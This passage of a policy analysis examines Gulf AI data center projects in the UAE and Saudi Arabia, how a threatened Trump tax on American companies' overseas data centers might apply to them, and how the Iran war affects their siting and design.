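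Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts. It is now testing their power, cooling and other systems before customers move in. The 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned capacity, and none of it seems to be in regular use yet. The UAE Embassy had promised 500 megawatts in 2026, but Reuters reported in September that only 200 were due this year.

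The first phase will need more chips than G42's known license allows. Humain expects an 84-megawatt expansion to hold about 27,000 chips. At that ratio, the 200-megawatt first phase would hold about 64,000, so the 35,000 G42 is licensed for would fill a little over half. OpenAI and Oracle would probably need to bring many of the remaining chips.

At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE has plenty of gas and sunshine, but it would still have to build power plants and grid connections on a huge scale.

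*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate. Microsoft has its own program in the UAE, worth $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

### Humain's plans

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up the AI company Humain in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco has a 49% stake, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' investment blog. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in the kingdom and says it is on schedule despite the war, the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in September.

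It has started on much less. Humain and DataVolt, another Saudi company, have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October Humain announced the 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia. The first chips are due by the end of this year and newer ones in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

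Saudi Arabia's Humain plans 84 megawatts of AI computing, and an unnamed American customer will get 50 of them, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain is therefore already offering the kind of rental that could let American companies avoid the tax.

Amazon is investing more directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* that the company has committed $5.3 billion to Saudi Arabia and plans to open a cloud region there this month. It will also provide 50 megawatts of AI capacity for Humain by 2028. Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Humain is expanding with Cisco and Nvidia's competitor AMD.

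Funding may limit Humain more than chip supply does. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public while the kingdom reins in its spending, and warns that the company could struggle to find customers. Nexithon Technologies reports that the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund agreed on 8 November to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for chips to fill 25 megawatts of data center capacity, and $373 million is for grid connections that could eventually serve one gigawatt.

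The chip loan is about $12 billion per gigawatt, a third of what Huang estimated for Nvidia's equipment, so Humain will probably need other funding even for those 25 megawatts. The larger loan suggests that Humain wants power connections ready before it has customers. If US companies stayed away, it could have a very large grid connection and little equipment to use it.

| Project | Planned power | Progress | Chips | Who owns the site |
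|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 gigawatts | First 200 megawatts built, in commissioning | 35,000 licensed for G42; more for US companies | G42 |
| Khazna, Ajman | 100 megawatts | Nearly ready | Not stated | G42 |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 gigawatts | First 100 megawatts under construction | Not stated | Saudi companies |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | 84 megawatts | First chips due by the end of 2026 | About 27,000 planned | Not stated, probably Humain |
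| Amazon's Saudi cloud region | Not stated | Due to open in December 2026 | Not stated | Not stated, probably Amazon |
| Amazon's AI capacity for Humain | 50 megawatts | Due by 2028 | Not stated | Not stated |

### Would the tax reach them?

A tax on construction would not cover the Abu Dhabi campus, because G42 is building it. It would not cover Oxagon either. It would most clearly apply to Amazon's $5.3 billion Saudi program. A 10% tax on the full amount would be $530 million, although some of that money is probably for equipment or running costs.

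A tax on equipment would be much more expensive in the UAE. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips there. If they owned four-fifths of the chips in a one-gigawatt site, they would have about $28 billion of Nvidia equipment at Huang's prices. A 10% tax would cost them $2.8 billion, or $14 billion for all 5 gigawatts.

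American companies could try to avoid the tax by letting G42 buy the chips and renting them from it. This is harder in the UAE than in Portugal, because the US government wanted American companies to run the data centers. The 2025 plan gives G42 a fifth of the chips, or at most 100,000 a year. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips only if "an approved American data center operator" ran them. Trump might therefore tax American companies for operating in data centers that his own administration pushed them into.

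The UAE's promotion to group A:5 may have loosened these limits. If G42 can now buy more chips without a license, the obvious way for US companies to avoid a tax on equipment would be to rent from G42.

### Trump against his own policy

Trump's main argument for the tax in November 2026 was that China would take the data centers if American companies went abroad. His officials had used the opposite argument for the Gulf deals. In October 2025 Sacks said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's had driven countries toward China, which implies that China gains customers when American companies stay home.

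His new position is closer to that of the deal's critics. Some administration officials and members of Congress questioned from the start whether the United States should put such a large site in a country with close business ties to Beijing. They could reasonably see the threat as support for their view, although Trump did not mention the Gulf in the reported remarks.

*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the chip approvals as a core part of Trump's "Compute Diplomacy". Soliman has also argued that Gulf data centers using American technology would help the United States spread its AI faster than China can spread its own. Taxing American companies for building data centers in the Gulf would make that harder.

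The tax could reduce investment in the United States. Under its agreement with Trump, the UAE has to finance American data centers at least as large as its own. If the tax limited Abu Dhabi's data centers to 1 gigawatt instead of 5, the UAE would have to finance 4 gigawatts less in the United States.

How much Emirati money adds to American computing power is debatable, though. Data centers in the United States are short of grid connections and communities willing to host them, and money doesn't directly solve either problem. If the UAE buys a share in a data center that an American company would have built anyway, the United States gains an investor but no extra computing power. The agreement is most valuable where the money pays for new power plants or for projects that couldn't otherwise get financing.

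### Reactions in the Gulf

The Emirati, Saudi and Qatari governments do not appear to have responded publicly to the threat, nor do G42 and Humain. Mollman's report of the briefing mentions no exemption for the Gulf states, and none has emerged since. The governments may be asking for one in private, which would make sense while Trump's officials are still working out what he meant.

The regional business press disagreed about the effect. On 23 November, MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) warned that the threat adds policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Three days later, Essaid's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, suggested that uncertainty over US policy and the turmoil at Nvidia could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

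A tax would make Amazon's plans in Saudi Arabia riskier, but it could also lead American companies to rent data centers from the Gulf companies Khazna and Humain. Those two would gain most if the tax covered construction but not rent, and little if it covered chips wherever American companies used them.

Gulf officials had sounded confident before the threat. In October Al Otaiba called the partnership with the United States "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*). G42 hasn't visibly changed course since. Khazna was already preparing for the next phase of the campus when it announced in December that the first two buildings were finished. This is only modest evidence that it expects its American partners to stay, because it probably made those preparations before 20 November.

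### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the attacks on its data centers, according to The Straits Times. Stan (2026) reports in *UAE minister* that the American software company Salesforce lost both of its UAE data centers on the first day of the war.

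Stargate UAE is an obvious target for Iran. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of its purported location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, now calls data centers "more important than bridges" and says the country will stop advertising where they are.

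The UAE is also changing the design. Four of the six people who told Reuters about the revisions expected a network of sites across the country instead of one giant campus. Officials are considering air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north. The first phase should go ahead roughly as planned with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was on track and that the company continually reviews the details.

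Spreading the data centers out makes it harder for Iran to destroy them all, but each site needs its own power, cooling and defenses. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. Spreading them out could also expose more of them to Trump's tax. If the tax exempted sites already under construction, a single campus might qualify as a whole, but data centers that G42's American partners later equipped in Fujairah or Ras Al Khaimah might not.

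For Trump, the war is a better argument against building in the Gulf than China is. If a missile destroys a data center, the American company using it loses expensive chips and disappoints its customers, even if someone else owns the building. But companies can see this risk themselves, and most seem to have decided to stay. The tax would raise their costs without making any site safer.

### What the Gulf states could do

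If American companies scaled back their projects, G42 and Humain could keep building with their own money and look for customers elsewhere. The UAE is well placed to serve India, East Africa and the rest of the Middle East. But both companies would still need American chips, and Humain could struggle to find customers even with American partners.

Chinese suppliers could fill only a small part of the gap for now. In 2025 Huawei offered UAE customers a few thousand older-model chips and remote access to better ones in China, NDTV reports, but had won little business by July. Accepting Chinese equipment would also risk the UAE's access to Nvidia. Al Otaiba has publicly ruled it out, saying "We are not hedging."

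The Gulf states' best option is probably to use their investment money as leverage. OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi this fall, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. American AI companies that want this money have good reason to lobby the White House on the Gulf states' behalf.

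The official pledges are weaker leverage than they look. The UAE's $1.4 trillion over ten years comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its economic output, and by October 2025 the country had not divided the sum into specific projects. Saudi Arabia's pledge is close to a full year of its output. Neither country is likely to invest that much, so a threat to withdraw the full sum would not be very believable. Delaying a few large projects that Trump has already celebrated would probably worry him more.

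Trump's officials could easily write an exemption by copying the matching rule from the UAE agreement. Companies would owe no tax on data centers in a country that financed at least as much capacity in the United States. The UAE has already promised to do this. To qualify, Saudi Arabia would have to commit part of its general pledge to data centers there. Google's Finnish project would still be taxable unless Finland, or perhaps Google itself, could meet the same test.
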